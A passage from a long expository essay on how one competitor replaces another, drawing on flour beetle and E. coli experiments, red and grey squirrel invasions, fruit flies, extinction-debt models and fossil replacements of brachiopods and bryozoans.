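The American ecologist Thomas Park spent twenty years studying competition between two flour beetles, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*. In the experiments he published in 1948, 1954 and 1957, one species always died out, according to *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* (Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues, 2003). *T. castaneum* won in hot, moist conditions and *T. confusum* in cool, dry ones. In intermediate climates either could win, even when Park started every culture in the same way.

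Ecologists have usually explained this by the strong mutual competition described earlier, in which starting numbers decide the winner. When those numbers are near the dividing line between a win for one species and a win for the other, a few chance births or deaths can decide the outcome. Flour beetles could compete this way because adults and larvae eat the eggs of both species, and adults also eat the pupae of both. The more common species therefore eats more of the rarer one's young, which increases its lead.

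However, eating a rival's young is direct harm, and Edmunds and colleagues describe it as the main way the beetles affect each other. Park's results do not show that the winner would have won without eating the other's young, so the beetles are better evidence about tipping and chance than about displacement without conflict.

Park's last experiment, which he published with P. H. Leslie and D. B. Mertz in 1968, varied the starting numbers from 4 to 64 adults of each species. One species died out in 24 of the 25 mixed cultures. In the other, which began with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*, both species survived until the experiment ended after 960 days, more than 30 generations. By day 270 this culture had fewer than ten adult *T. castaneum* and more than a hundred *T. confusum*. The experimenters expected *T. castaneum* to die out, but it held at 10 to 21 adults for nearly a year while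 *T. confusum* fell from 120 to 55. A culture that had begun with twice as many of each species lost its *T. castaneum* on day 510.

Edmunds and colleagues suggest that the beetles in the exceptional culture had begun to eat more of each other's eggs. In their model, which tracks larvae, pupae and adults separately, this can make both populations rise and fall together, so that fewer adults and larvae are present to eat eggs and pupae when those are plentiful. The idea is speculative, because Park's team counted only adults and the model could not be fitted to their data. Even so, the culture is a reason not to treat a very small share as proof that a competitor will die out.

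### A competitor that was behind but adapted faster

Gause and Park assumed that their competitors' abilities were more or less fixed. Bacteria offer a closer test of the growing-advantage model, because they evolve quickly enough for an experimenter to watch one side improve. In 1988 Richard Lenski, now at Michigan State University, started twelve flasks of genetically identical *E. coli* on a limited supply of glucose (The New York Times, 2011). Every 500 generations his group freezes a sample that it can revive later.

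In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues returned to a sample from generation 500 of one flask. The sample contained several genetically distinct groups, one of which carried mutations in *topA* and *rbs* that would spread through the whole population between generations 1,000 and 1,500. The researchers called these bacteria the *eventual winners* and the others the *eventual losers*, and chose two clones (strains grown from a single cell) of each.

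In direct competition, the eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers, although the researchers had expected them to be ahead already. *Fitness* here means growth rate relative to a competitor in the same flask. All four clones were between 13 and 23 per cent fitter than the original ancestor, so both sides had improved. If the gap between them had stayed constant, the eventual winners would have died out in about 350 generations. The researchers also found no sign that either side gained an advantage when it became rare, which might have protected a shrinking group.

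One possible explanation was luck, which Lenski compared to a weak card player beating a stronger one by drawing a royal flush. The other was *evolvability*, which Woods and colleagues define as the fitness a lineage can be expected to gain when it evolves from a given genetic starting point, for a given time, in a given environment. If the eventual winners had only been lucky, their descendants should not, on average, overtake the losers' descendants when evolution starts again from the same point.

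The researchers therefore replayed it, starting ten populations from each of the four clones and letting all forty evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two sides had coexisted in the original flask. About half the bacteria in each population carried a harmless genetic marker. When a bacterium gained a useful mutation, its descendants inherited its marker, or lack of one, and multiplied, which shifted the ratio of marked to unmarked bacteria. The researchers could tell from these shifts when a mutation was spreading and how large its benefit was.

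The ratios swung earlier and more steeply in the eventual winners' populations. The winners' first successful mutations gave an advantage 1.8 percentage points larger than the losers' did, but the winners were still about 4.5 per cent behind. At the end, the researchers took one clone at random from each population and competed the winners' descendants against the losers'. The winners' descendants now led by about 2.1 per cent on average. The significance test in Woods and colleagues implies that a difference at least that large would be expected about once in forty experiments if the two sides were equal.

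Woods and colleagues stressed that the result is a matter of probability, since some of the winners' descendants still lost to some of the losers'. The New York Times was less careful and concluded that good fortune did not explain the winners' success. But the eventual winners also had to survive long enough for their greater potential to matter. If the gap had closed evenly over the 883 generations, from 6.3 per cent behind to 2.1 per cent ahead, the two sides would have drawn level after about 660 generations, long after a constant gap would have eliminated the eventual winners. The narrowing gap would have slowed their decline, but on a logarithmic scale they would still have gone about 95 per cent of the way to extinction. Real improvements came in jumps, so an early one could have made survival much easier and a late one could have made it impossible.

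### Why the leaders fell behind

A higher mutation rate does not explain why the winners adapted faster. Woods and colleagues sequenced eight evolved clones and found 16 new mutations in the four descended from the eventual winners and 15 in the four descended from the eventual losers. The only original clone with a mutation in a gene for DNA repair or copying was one of the eventual losers.

The eventual winners and losers differed in how much they benefited from later mutations. The gene *spoT* helps control many other genes, and the *spoT* mutation that spread in the original flask raises the ancestor's fitness by about 9 per cent. In the replays, *spoT* mutations turned up in 6 of the 20 clones from the winners' side and in none of the 20 from the losers' side. When the researchers inserted the original *spoT* mutation into one clone of each type, it gave the eventual winner a large benefit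 but the eventual loser no significant benefit.

The researchers suspected *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly the bacterium coils its DNA. Both the winners and the losers had a mutation in this gene, and the two mutations changed adjacent amino acids in the protein. The researchers put each version into the ancestor, with and without the *spoT* mutation. The *spoT* mutation gave about the same benefit with the winners' version of *topA* as it did alone, but little or no benefit with the losers' version, *topA1*.

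The losers' mutation had thus closed a route to improvement that had been open to their ancestor and was still open to the winners. Biologists call it *epistasis* when one mutation changes the value of another. This interaction accounts for only part of the reversal. *spoT* mutations appeared in fewer than a third of the winners' replays, and the winners needed several mutations to get ahead, so Woods and colleagues think that other interactions contributed. Improvements that both sides could make probably mattered less. For example, mutations in another gene, *pykF*, appeared in seven of the eight sequenced clones, on both sides.

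### Current performance and further improvement

At generation 500, the eventual losers were growing faster than the eventual winners, and they had gained more fitness since the two sides shared an ancestor. Only the rate of improvement after generation 500 predicted the winner, but the eventual winners would still have looked weaker after each side gained one more successful mutation.

The timing of improvement therefore matters when using it as a warning sign. A competitor that leads because of early gains may have few left to make, so a trend that includes those gains may favour a competitor that is about to stall. Comparing recent improvements, preferably several, is more useful.

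Woods and colleagues could make this comparison because they had a frozen sample and forty replays. A market or a profession has only one history, in which a lucky run and a greater capacity to improve can look the same for a long time. The study's evidence is also limited to one flask out of twelve, with two clones on each side. But the researchers expect similar reversals in other large asexual populations, where competing lineages can collect several useful mutations before any one takes over. Massimo Pigliucci, a specialist in evolvability who was not one of the paper's authors, told The New York Times that the paper was "a brilliant piece of work" because it documented evolvability making a difference to real organisms.

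### What laboratory contests leave out

Researchers can repeat these contests and insert single mutations, which makes this evidence about cause much stronger than a historical record could provide. To do so, they remove much of what surrounds a contest elsewhere, including refuges. Gause showed how much a refuge can matter in a separate experiment with *P. caudatum* and a predator, *Didinium*. In clear liquid, the predators always ate all the prey and then starved. When he left sediment in which the prey could shelter, tubes that had started alike ended differently. In one batch, the predators had eaten all the prey in 4 of 30 tubes after two days. In another, they had died out in 8 of 25 tubes after six days and left only prey. The experiment shows that a place to hide can make a predictable outcome uncertain, although it involved predation rather than displacement without conflict.

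The experiments also cannot show how often an outside shock starts or speeds up a decline, because Gause, Park, and Woods and colleagues all kept conditions as constant as they could. Park's results do suggest that a lasting change in climate could favour a different winner.

Finally, microbes and beetles cannot respond to a competitor on purpose. The eventual losers in Lenski's flasks could improve only through chance mutations, and they could not acquire the winners' version of *topA* because the bacteria reproduce asexually. A firm can copy a rival's method, hire its staff or abandon an early choice that holds it back. An early success therefore probably limits an incumbent that can see what its competitor is doing less than it limited the bacteria.

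## Invasive species in the field

Wild populations compete in changing weather and uneven habitat, and each contest usually happens only once. Red and grey squirrels come closest to a repeated experiment, because greys have replaced reds both in Britain and Ireland, where many greys carry squirrelpox, and in Italy, where the virus is absent.

### Replacement without squirrelpox

The greys' advantage in Italy seems to come mainly from food. Wauters and colleagues report that greys weigh about twice as much as reds. In broadleaf woods, greys gain 17 to 23 per cent in weight by late autumn, while reds gain about 10 per cent. Greys also digest acorns well, unlike reds. When researchers fed captive squirrels only acorns, the greys thrived and several reds died.

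Red and grey squirrels both bury nuts in autumn and dig them up over the winter and spring. In an Italian wood without greys, reds recovered nearly all the food energy they had buried. In a wood with greys they recovered 66 per cent, and researchers saw greys digging up hazelnuts and walnuts that reds had hidden. Adult reds in the two woods took in similar amounts of energy in most seasons. But in spring, as the stores ran out, the reds whose ranges overlapped most with those of greys ate less and weighed less.

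In 2004, Gurnell, Wauters and others compared red squirrel populations with and without greys in northern Italy and northern England. Adult survival and spring breeding were about the same, but only about 20 per cent of red females bred in summer where greys were present, against about 50 per cent where they were absent, perhaps because the females were too thin by late spring. Recruitment in Italy was 12 per cent with greys and 26 per cent without, and it fell further as greys became more numerous. Red populations therefore lose young before they lose adults. Wauters, Lurz and Gurnell found that greys in the English plantation had a recruitment rate of 41 per cent, about three times that of the reds there.

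Red squirrels in that plantation were no scarcer than in a similar forest without greys, although greys outnumbered them by about four to one, so counting the reds would not have revealed a problem. The plantation also had a better seed crop and might have held more reds without the greys. Changes in population size lag behind changes in recruitment because adults live for several years. *Disease threats posed by alien species* (Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, 2005) puts the yearly death rate of adult reds at 23 per cent. At that rate, a population with no recruits would still have 59 per cent of its adults after two years and 27 per cent after five.

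Researchers do not yet know why young reds fail to settle near greys. They may find no space, grow too slowly or die sooner. Stress may also be a cause. Reds living beside greys had about three times the normal level of stress hormones in their droppings, and the level fell within two months when researchers removed the greys. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers changed one thing. It establishes that greys cause the stress, but not that the stress stops young reds from settling.

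Red squirrels in Italy catch a gut worm from grey squirrels. Where the two species live together, it infects about 61 per cent of the reds. Nobody has yet calculated how much the worm adds to the effect of competition on whole populations.

### How much the virus adds

Strauss (2012) reviews *disease-mediated invasions*, in which a shared infection harms the native species more than the invader. Squirrelpox, for example, usually kills a red squirrel 10 to 15 days after it falls ill, while grey squirrels can carry the virus for months.

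The 25-fold speed-up mentioned earlier comes from Rushton and colleagues' comparison of field records, though later papers often attribute it to modelling. Red squirrels lost 76 km² of range a year in Cumbria and 92 km² in Norfolk, where the virus was present, compared with 3.6 km² in Italy and 4.4 km² in Scotland, where it was absent.

These figures are areas, so they depend partly on how much range the reds had to lose. The Italian figure also does not cover the later part of the greys' spread. In Piedmont, the losses described earlier come to at least 1,000 km² between 1970 and 2010, or at least 25 km² a year, which would make the losses in the British regions no more than about four times faster. As a share of their starting range, reds lost about 16 per cent a year in Cumbria from 1993 to 2002 and about 2.4 per cent a year in Piedmont, a ratio of nearly seven. The virus very probably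 speeds up replacement, but these records do not support a single estimate of how much, and the regions also differ in their woodland.

Rushton and colleagues mapped sightings of red and grey squirrels in Cumbria, many of them from the public, onto squares of 4 km². Reds occupied about 240 squares every year from 1993 to 1997, while greys spread in from the south-east. By 2002, reds occupied fewer than 50. In squares that had both species, they overlapped for 3.3 years on average.

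This looks like a triggered decline, and 23 of the 27 records of diseased reds date from 1998. However, a square counted as occupied until the year of its last recorded red, so the population may have been thinning during the five flat years. Less thorough recording in the last years would also have exaggerated the fall. The cause of the timing is uncertain too. The cluster in 1998 fits an outside shock, but the odds of finding a diseased red in a square roughly doubled with each year greys had been there, which suggests that the greys' spread determined the timing.

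Rushton and colleagues also simulated the invasion, assuming that the two species affected each other only by passing on the virus. The simulation matched the red squirrels' decline well, but the match is weaker evidence for disease than it seems, because nobody had measured how often squirrels met or infected one another, and the researchers chose the rates that fitted best.

*European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* (Chantrey, Dale and colleagues, 2014) describes a single squirrelpox outbreak on the Sefton coast near Liverpool. Volunteers counted squirrels along fixed routes twice a year from 2002 to 2012, and pathologists examined 448 dead reds. The red population was stable until autumn 2007, then fell by 87 per cent by March 2009. Infected carcases rose from about six a year to more than 70, then dropped to three. Infected greys probably started the outbreak,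 but sick reds shed much more of the virus and did most of the spreading. Chantrey and colleagues used antibodies from reds caught afterwards to estimate that about 8 per cent of exposed reds survive, but they had only five survivors to base this on.

The red squirrels at Sefton later returned to roughly their earlier numbers. A culling programme had kept grey squirrels scarce there, and six of the eight areas studied had none. In Cumbria, greys already occupied much of the land when the reds died. An epidemic can therefore empty a wood without changing which species occupies it in the long run. The outcome depends on which species is in a position to repopulate it. Because greys were scarce at Sefton, the study provided little information about competition, and its failure to find an effect of grey density is not evidence that competition is harmless.

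A smaller study in north Wales suggests similar losses. According to *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks*, only 4 of 23 red squirrels marked in June 2020 were known to be present after an outbreak that autumn. The researchers could trap in only part of the wood, so some of the others may have moved rather than died. A 2017 outbreak in the same area had caused no visible loss of range.

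A squirrelpox epidemic accelerates at first, as tipping does, because each sick red squirrel infects others, but it also reduces the number left to infect. On the Sefton coast, areas with many cases had fewer new ones 18 to 24 months later, presumably because too few reds remained to pass the virus on. Squirrelpox is therefore closer to a series of shocks that the entrant delivers than to tipping.

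### When a predator came back

The recovery of red squirrels in Ireland began in the midlands. By 2014 grey squirrels had become rare across about 9,000 km² there, and reds were returning after an absence of 30 years. The pine marten's range in Ireland roughly tripled between 2007 and 2019. Over the same period greys disappeared from 85 per cent of the large map squares that they had shared with martens in 2007.

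Martens eat both red and grey squirrels but catch more greys. Where both were available, grey remains turned up in 12 per cent of marten droppings and red remains in about 4 per cent. An experiment in Northern Ireland suggests why. When researchers put marten scent on feeders, reds, which unlike greys evolved alongside martens, visited less often and became more watchful, while greys kept feeding and became less watchful.

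The greys' advantage had thus depended on the near-absence of a predator. When martens returned, the reds' growth rate overtook the greys', although the reds had not become any better at finding food or resisting disease. An incumbent can recover without improving if something else weakens the entrant. Here predation weakened the greys, so the reversal was not peaceful, even though the original displacement largely was.

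Pine martens are of limited use against grey squirrels because they avoid towns, where greys do well and from which greys can recolonise the countryside. In Northern Ireland, martens helped red squirrels in native broadleaf woods but reduced their numbers in conifer plantations. Reds hold out longest against greys in such plantations, so the places that protect them from greys may expose them to martens. Most of this evidence comes from surveys, which show that grey numbers fall as marten numbers rise but do not rule out every other cause. Researchers have found no sign of a similar effect in Italy.

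People have deliberately produced the same reversal on Anglesey, a Welsh island of 714 km². After a campaign removed the island's grey squirrels, its small remaining population of red squirrels recovered, helped by reds brought in from elsewhere. By 2009 reds had crossed the narrow strait to the mainland, where they had previously died out. Such removals are the closest thing to a field experiment on how greys replace reds, and they show that greys were suppressing the reds, whether through competition, infection or both.

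### Fruit flies and leafminers

Competition can displace an incumbent quickly without any epidemic. The mango fruit fly, an African species, and the Oriental fruit fly, an Asian one, both lay their eggs in ripening mangoes. The Oriental fly reached Kenya in the early 2000s. Clarke and Measham (2022), in *Competition*, cite a field series by Ekesi and others, begun before the invasion and running from 2001 to 2008, in which the Oriental fly displaced the mango fly in Kenyan mangoes. In a series from Tahiti, covering 1998 to 2009, the Oriental fly replaced two other fruit flies, including the Queensland fruit fly, which had itself invaded from Australia.

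The Oriental fly lives and reproduces for longer than its rivals. Its larvae also grow faster, so they eat more of a shared fruit before it is gone. Some of its advantage comes from direct interference, because females may drive other flies away from a fruit and larvae can suppress their competitors. Faster growth would favour the Oriental fly even without this interference, but the Kenyan series cannot show whether it would have been enough to displace the rivals.

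An incumbent that loses a crop can also survive when competition pushes it into a refuge it could already use. In Benin the two flies share the mango season, with the mango fly most common early and the Oriental fly later. Clarke and Measham think this mostly reflects the mango fly's old preference for the dry season, because the pattern appeared very soon after the Oriental fly arrived. On the island of La Réunion, resident flies abandoned some fruits that invaders dominated and made more use of others they had seldom touched. Elsewhere the weaker species retreated uphill.

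The winners are fairly predictable. *Bactrocera*, the Oriental fly's genus, usually displaces *Ceratitis*, the mango fly's genus, and *Ceratitis* usually displaces the American genus *Anastrepha*. People in Kenya could have used earlier invasions elsewhere as a warning.

In other insects, the same species does not always win. *Niche comparison among two invasive leafminer species and their parasitoid Opius biroi* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes two American flies whose larvae tunnel through leaves. *Liriomyza trifolii* displaced *L. sativae* in China and western North America, but *L. sativae* displaced *L. trifolii* in Japan. Researchers attribute the outcome in the first two regions partly to insecticides, which *L. trifolii* tolerates better. For Japan, they point to the higher fertility of *L. sativae* and to different effects of parasitic wasps. A species' past success is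 therefore a good guide to future success only where the conditions behind it still hold.

### How often competition ends in exclusion

The squirrel and fruit fly cases are famous because the incumbents were displaced so widely. Xing and colleagues also report figures from a broader 1995 review of plant-eating insects by Robert Denno and two co-authors, which found competition in 76 per cent of 193 pairs of species. In 84 per cent of the competing cases, one species suffered much more than the other. Yet large-scale exclusion occurred in only 11 per cent of cases among sap-sucking insects and 3 per cent among chewing insects.

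Even these figures are hard to apply to insects in general. Researchers tend to study pairs they already suspect of competing, which probably inflates the 76 per cent. The low rates of exclusion may be underestimates, since a study that lasts a few seasons will miss an exclusion that takes decades. Still, an entrant that harms an incumbent clearly does not always replace it, as the equations for competing populations also imply.

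The ecologist Mark Davis argued in 2003 that introduced predators and diseases have wiped out many native species, especially on islands and in lakes, but that introduced competitors have rarely done so. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, acknowledge that older migrations of species also caused few, if any, known extinctions through competition. One explanation is that every species faces the same trade-offs. A plant that puts more into seeds has less left for roots and leaves, so no newcomer can be best at everything.

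Catford and colleagues reply that people now help some species escape these trade-offs, and that the resulting losses may be local and slow. Gardeners and farmers keep planting an introduced species, which supplies seed that it does not have to produce in the wild. Importers often leave its pests and diseases behind. The native species it displaces may survive for generations after their eventual loss has become certain. Ecologists call such pending losses an *extinction debt*.

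Their model shows how the delay arises. Suppose two plants share a landscape of many small sites. Let p₁ be the fraction of sites that the stronger competitor holds and p₂ the fraction that the weaker one holds. With only two species the equations are

dp₁/dt = (c₁·p₁ + h)·(1 − p₁) − m·p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂·p₂·(1 − p₁ − p₂) − (m + c₁·p₁ + h)·p₂

Here c₁ and c₂ measure how fast each plant colonises new sites, m is the death rate, and h is the supply of the stronger plant's seed from gardens or farms. The stronger plant can take any site it does not already hold. The weaker plant can take only empty sites and loses a site whenever the stronger one arrives, so it survives by colonising faster.

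With m = 0.05, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.3 a year, and no outside seed (h = 0), the stronger plant settles at half the sites and the weaker one at a sixth. If gardens supply seed at h = 0.02, the stronger plant rises only from 50 to 62 per cent of sites, but the weaker one can no longer replace its losses. It loses half its sites in about 21 years, when it is still widespread, and takes about 190 years to fall to 1 per cent of its original level.

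Catford and colleagues ran the full model with 20 species and gave one of them an outside supply of seed. Abundances changed gradually, and three, five or seven of the ten weaker species eventually died out, depending on the size of the supply. The stronger competitors were unaffected. Losses were greater when disturbance, such as fire or mowing, also raised every species' death rate.

The model shows that such debts are possible, but not how common they are. It assumes that a stronger plant always displaces a weaker one, which often doesn't happen in nature. The idea is also difficult to refute while a species survives, because survival is consistent with both Davis's view and a delayed extinction. Recruitment is a better test than population size. The English plantation with plenty of adult red squirrels but few recruits looked much like a population in debt. The Irish case shows that such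 a population can avoid extinction if conditions change before the last animals die.

### Slow starts and fading advantages

An introduced species may seem harmless for decades. Someone released four grey squirrels near Turin in 1948, but their descendants began to spread widely only in the late 1970s, mostly along rivers. By 1990 they occupied 900 km², and by 2012 more than 2,000 km².

Steady growth can produce such a lag without any change in the 1970s. If four squirrels increase by 20 per cent a year, they number about 25 after ten years, 150 after twenty and 950 after thirty. Only the last stage attracts attention. A change in the entrant's advantage would bend the logit line, but nobody made the early counts of both species needed to detect it.

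People can also make an entrant seem to spread faster than it would on its own. After the first release in Britain, landowners brought in grey squirrels from America at least eight more times and moved them around Britain and Ireland about 19 times by 1929. Genetic studies suggest that this help was critical to the greys' spread, so the speed of that spread only partly reflects the squirrels' own abilities.

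Gioria and Osborne (2014), in *Resource competition in plant invasions*, conclude that invading plants often outcompete natives only in the early stages. One possible reason is that invaders escape their natural enemies at first but acquire enemies later. European plants that have settled in the United States carry, on average, 84 per cent fewer kinds of fungi and 24 per cent fewer viruses than at home, according to a survey of 473 species that Catford and colleagues cite. Not all invaders keep such a benefit. Invaders also often gain more than natives from extra soil nutrients, and natives may do better again when nutrient levels fall.

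Forecasters tend to overestimate an entrant's growth when its advantage is fading, the opposite of the error they make when it is growing. Suppose an entrant starts with a 1 per cent share and an advantage of 0.2 a year, which then shrinks by 0.01 each year. Forecasters who extend the first year's growth in a straight line will predict that the entrant holds half the total after 23 years. But its advantage reaches zero in year 20, when its share is only about 7 per cent, and the share stays there if the advantage remains at zero.

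Gioria and Osborne warn that many experiments grow a dominant invader beside a minor native plant, which would probably lose to a dominant native as well. When dominant invaders were compared with dominant natives, they were not better competitors. Part of an entrant's apparent advantage may therefore come from the choice of opponent.

### Competition, habitat and disease in the same record

The possible causes of the red squirrel's decline in Britain overlap in time. The decline steepened in the 1920s, before the greys' most dramatic expansion, which *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* dates to 1930–1945. Loss of woodland may explain some of the earlier fall. Observers had reported outbreaks of a skin disease in reds by the 1930s, but researchers did not isolate the virus until the 1980s, so its role in the first half of the century is uncertain. Wildlife Online's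 *What is squirrel pox & when did it arrive in Britain?* suggests that the disease reached some regions several years before the greys did.

Models have not settled what caused the red squirrel's decline, because different causes can produce similar maps. A 1989 modelling study that included competition but no disease produced waves of grey squirrels that advanced at a realistic speed, and it suggested that competition alone could explain the loss of reds across large parts of Britain. Chantrey and colleagues note that later models of Norfolk could not reproduce the rate and pattern of the decline without the squirrelpox virus. The Cumbrian model of Rushton and colleagues then matched the data with the virus and no competition.

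Habitat further complicates the comparison because it affects both competition and contact between the species. In Craigvinean Forest in Scotland, reds and greys lived together for up to 30 years, compared with about three years in a typical shared square in Cumbria. The absence of the virus may explain part of the difference, but the Scottish reds fed mainly in Norway spruce and the greys in mixed woodland along streams, which would have slowed replacement anyway. *A discrete model for the growth and spread of the Scottish populations* still describes the reasons for the greys' success as unclear.

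Most invasions have been studied far less than this one. Gioria and Osborne cite a review of 150 papers on the effects of introduced plants. Most of the papers named competition for resources as a major cause, but fewer than 5 per cent had confirmed the mechanism.

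## Replacement of one group by another in the fossil record

Fossils extend the evidence from decades to hundreds of millions of years, and record many cases in which one large group of animals dwindled while another with a similar way of life spread. Palaeontologists can seldom count individual animals over such spans, so they usually count *genera*, groups of closely related species, and estimate how fast new genera appear and old ones die out. The appearance of new genera is called *origination* and is the counterpart of recruitment in a single population.

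Palaeontologists call it a *double wedge* when one group narrows on a chart while another widens. Many have read this pattern as evidence of competition. Liow and Quental (2025), in *Biotic interactions and their consequences for macroevolution*, point out that global studies often do not check whether the two groups actually interacted. The same pattern can appear when the climate changes in a way that suits only one group, or when a newcomer spreads into habitats the older group never used.

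Armoured jawless fish declined and died out between about 390 and 360 million years ago, while jawed vertebrates spread. The two groups overlapped in time, region and body size, but *Discriminating signal from noise in the fossil record of early vertebrates* notes that the jawless fish seem to have fed on small particles in mud or water, whereas jawed vertebrates had far more varied diets and often hunted.

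One way around the problem is to study a case where the competition is undisputed. In *The end of the line*, Strotz and Lieberman (2023) measured the main working traits of steam locomotives and found that the traits began to shift in one direction as soon as a direct competitor appeared. A similar shift in a fossil group would be better evidence of competition than a falling count of genera, but fossils rarely preserve this much evidence of what an animal could do.

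### Brachiopods and clams

Brachiopods are filter-feeding sea animals with two shells. They dominated most shallow seabeds in the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 252 million years ago. Today they are far less diverse than bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. The naturalist Louis Agassiz argued in 1857 that the two groups' histories showed that clams were generally superior, and textbooks long taught that bivalves gradually outcompeted brachiopods.

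Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, plotted clam and brachiopod genera separately for the periods before and after the end-Permian mass extinction. Within each period, the two groups tended to rise and fall together, although competition should make one fall as the other rises. Clams increased in both periods and brachiopods held steady. Gould and Calloway concluded that the extinction itself caused the apparent replacement, because it affected brachiopods severely and clams relatively little.

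Their evidence does not rule out competition. They acknowledged that both counts may rise together partly because more rock survives from some periods than from others. Brachiopods' share of the total also fell while their count held steady, but this could have happened because clams became more numerous without taking anything from them. Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) found in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* that burrowing species made up a growing fraction of bivalves in the Triassic and Jurassic, whereas most brachiopods live on the surface of the seabed.

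*Revisiting the bivalve and brachiopod saga using new tools and data* (Liow, 2015) recounts how several researchers later revived the idea that brachiopods were inferior. In the same year, Liow, Reitan and Harnik published a statistical reanalysis that compared rates of origination and extinction instead of counts. To allow for missing fossils, they borrowed a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations by marking, releasing and recapturing animals. They treated each genus as a marked animal and each slice of geological time as a trapping session. If many genera vanish from one slice and reappear in the next, the record must be missing many others too.

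They then tested whether changes in one rate came before changes in another. Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades ‘compete’*, set out the equations for this approach. If X is one rate, such as bivalve extinction, and Y is another, such as brachiopod origination, then

dY = −α·(Y − μ_Y − β·(X − μ_X))·dt + σ·dB

Here μ_X and μ_Y are the long-term averages, α measures how strongly Y returns to its usual level, and σ·dB adds random fluctuations. X has no effect on Y when β is zero, but when β is positive, a rise in X raises the level towards which Y moves, so Y follows X after a delay. Economists call this *Granger causality*, meaning that past values of one series help predict another. This is weaker than ordinary causation, because an unmeasured third factor could drive both.

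Liow, Reitan and Harnik found that new brachiopod genera appeared faster after bivalve extinctions, as one would expect if bivalves had been occupying places that brachiopods could use. Guo and colleagues object that brachiopod extinctions predicted the appearance of new brachiopod genera in the same way. A mass extinction that struck both groups, followed by a recovery of both, would produce both patterns without any competition.

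Guo and colleagues estimated origination and extinction rates from about 332,000 fossil occurrences. At the end of the Permian, brachiopods had an extinction rate almost double that of bivalves. Bivalves began to recover at once, while brachiopods took about two million years longer, perhaps because they tolerated the very hot seas less well. The brachiopod orders that survived or arose after the extinction later regained their Permian diversity. Brachiopod origination slowed when bivalves were diverse, but so did bivalve origination, and the relationship disappeared in periods without a mass extinction.

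This is strong evidence that bivalves did not hold brachiopods back during the first 100 million years after the extinction, but it is less informative about later periods. Guo and colleagues attribute today's gap partly to a burst of new bivalve genera in the Cretaceous and Cenozoic that brachiopods did not match. Their detailed analysis of causes ends with the Jurassic, however, and they leave open what kept brachiopod origination low after that. In cage experiments, mussels raised the death rate of brachiopods, especially where predators were absent, so competition can happen on a small scale.

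### Bryozoans and their overgrowth contests

Bryozoans are tiny filter feeders that live in colonies, many of which form crusts on rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other, and fossils can preserve the overgrowth. Cyclostomes were the dominant bryozoans for about 100 million years. Cheilostomes appeared in the Late Jurassic, roughly 150 million years ago. *Biotic and environmental dynamics through the Late Jurassic–Early Cretaceous transition* reports that they diversified little until late in the Early Cretaceous, about 40 million years later.

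McKinney (1995), in *One hundred million years of competitive interactions between bryozoan clades*, compiled overgrowth contests from the past 100 million years and found that cheilostomes consistently won about 66 per cent of them, with no increase over time. Overgrowth harms the loser directly, so these wins alone do not show that cheilostomes displaced their competitors without conflict.

Cyclostomes, the losing group, have survived partly by reaching empty space early. For *Clade Perseverance From Mesozoic to Present*, Barnes (2002) hung slate panels in an Irish sea lough and recorded what settled on them. Cyclostomes and cheilostomes arrived in similar numbers, but cyclostomes peaked in May and cheilostomes in July. On panels left undisturbed at 12 metres, cyclostomes covered the most space at first, then gave way to cheilostomes, worms and sponges. Many contests involving cyclostomes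 also ended in a lasting tie, with neither colony overgrowing the other.

In *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*, Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000) used a *coupled logistic model* to test whether such contests could explain the global history. The model resembles the competition equations for two populations, but it counts taxa instead of individuals. It matched the observed history once they added a sudden loss with the date and size of the end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago. It also predicted that cyclostomes would lose diversity slowly, because their extinction rate was low. The match shows that competition and a mass extinction could together have produced the record, but not that they did, because fossils do not reveal all the values the model needs.

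Lidgard and colleagues later tested the link between local and global change with 40,190 fossil occurrences. They had too few overgrowth contests for statistical analysis, so they used each group's share of the species found together at a site. Cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes at the average site about 85 to 75 million years ago, and in global counts of genera about 77 to 69 million years ago. Both shifts came before the end-Cretaceous extinction, so it cannot have started the replacement, though it may have interrupted it. Barnes reports that cheilostomes took longer than cyclostomes to regain their former abundance, at least 5 million years and possibly 25.

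The local shares did not help predict global rates of origination or extinction in either group. A rise in cheilostome origination also did not predict lower origination or higher extinction among cyclostomes, as it would under simple displacement. The best-supported link was between the two groups' extinction rates, each of which helped predict the other, but the support was moderate and the plausible range for each effect included zero.

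With only 33 time intervals, the test could easily have missed a real effect. But the global number of cyclostome genera also shows no sustained fall, while cheilostomes have kept diversifying, so the cyclostomes' share of genera fell much more than their number. Cheilostomes were producing new genera faster than cyclostomes well before cheilostomes became the majority at local sites.

### Replacement that waits for vacancies

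An entrant can replace an incumbent without causing any extinctions. Rosenzweig and McCord (1991), in *Incumbent replacement*, proposed that established species usually keep their places until they die out for other reasons, and that species with a better design then supply most of the successors. They call such a design a *key adaptation*, meaning one that improves some function while impairing others less than earlier designs did.

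A simple version of the idea shows how it limits the pace. Suppose there is a fixed number of places for species, every species has the same extinction rate μ, and an entrant species is w times as likely as an incumbent species to fill a vacancy. If f is the entrants' share, then

df/dt = μ·f·(1 − f)·(w − 1)/(1 + (w − 1)·f)

The incumbents' share cannot fall faster than the rate μ, however large w is. If 5 per cent of species die out every million years and entrants are twice as likely to fill each vacancy, the entrants' share takes about 56 million years to rise from 10 to 50 per cent. If entrants filled every vacancy, it would still take 12 million years.

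A mass extinction opens many places at once. In this example, one that killed three quarters of each group would raise the entrants' share from 10 to about 27 per cent by the time the survivors' descendants had filled the gaps. Ordinary extinctions would take 28 million years to produce the same change. The mass extinction speeds up replacement even though both groups lose the same proportion, but only if the entrants are better at filling vacancies. At the end of the Permian, by contrast, brachiopods and bivalves suffered unequal losses, which were enough to change their shares.

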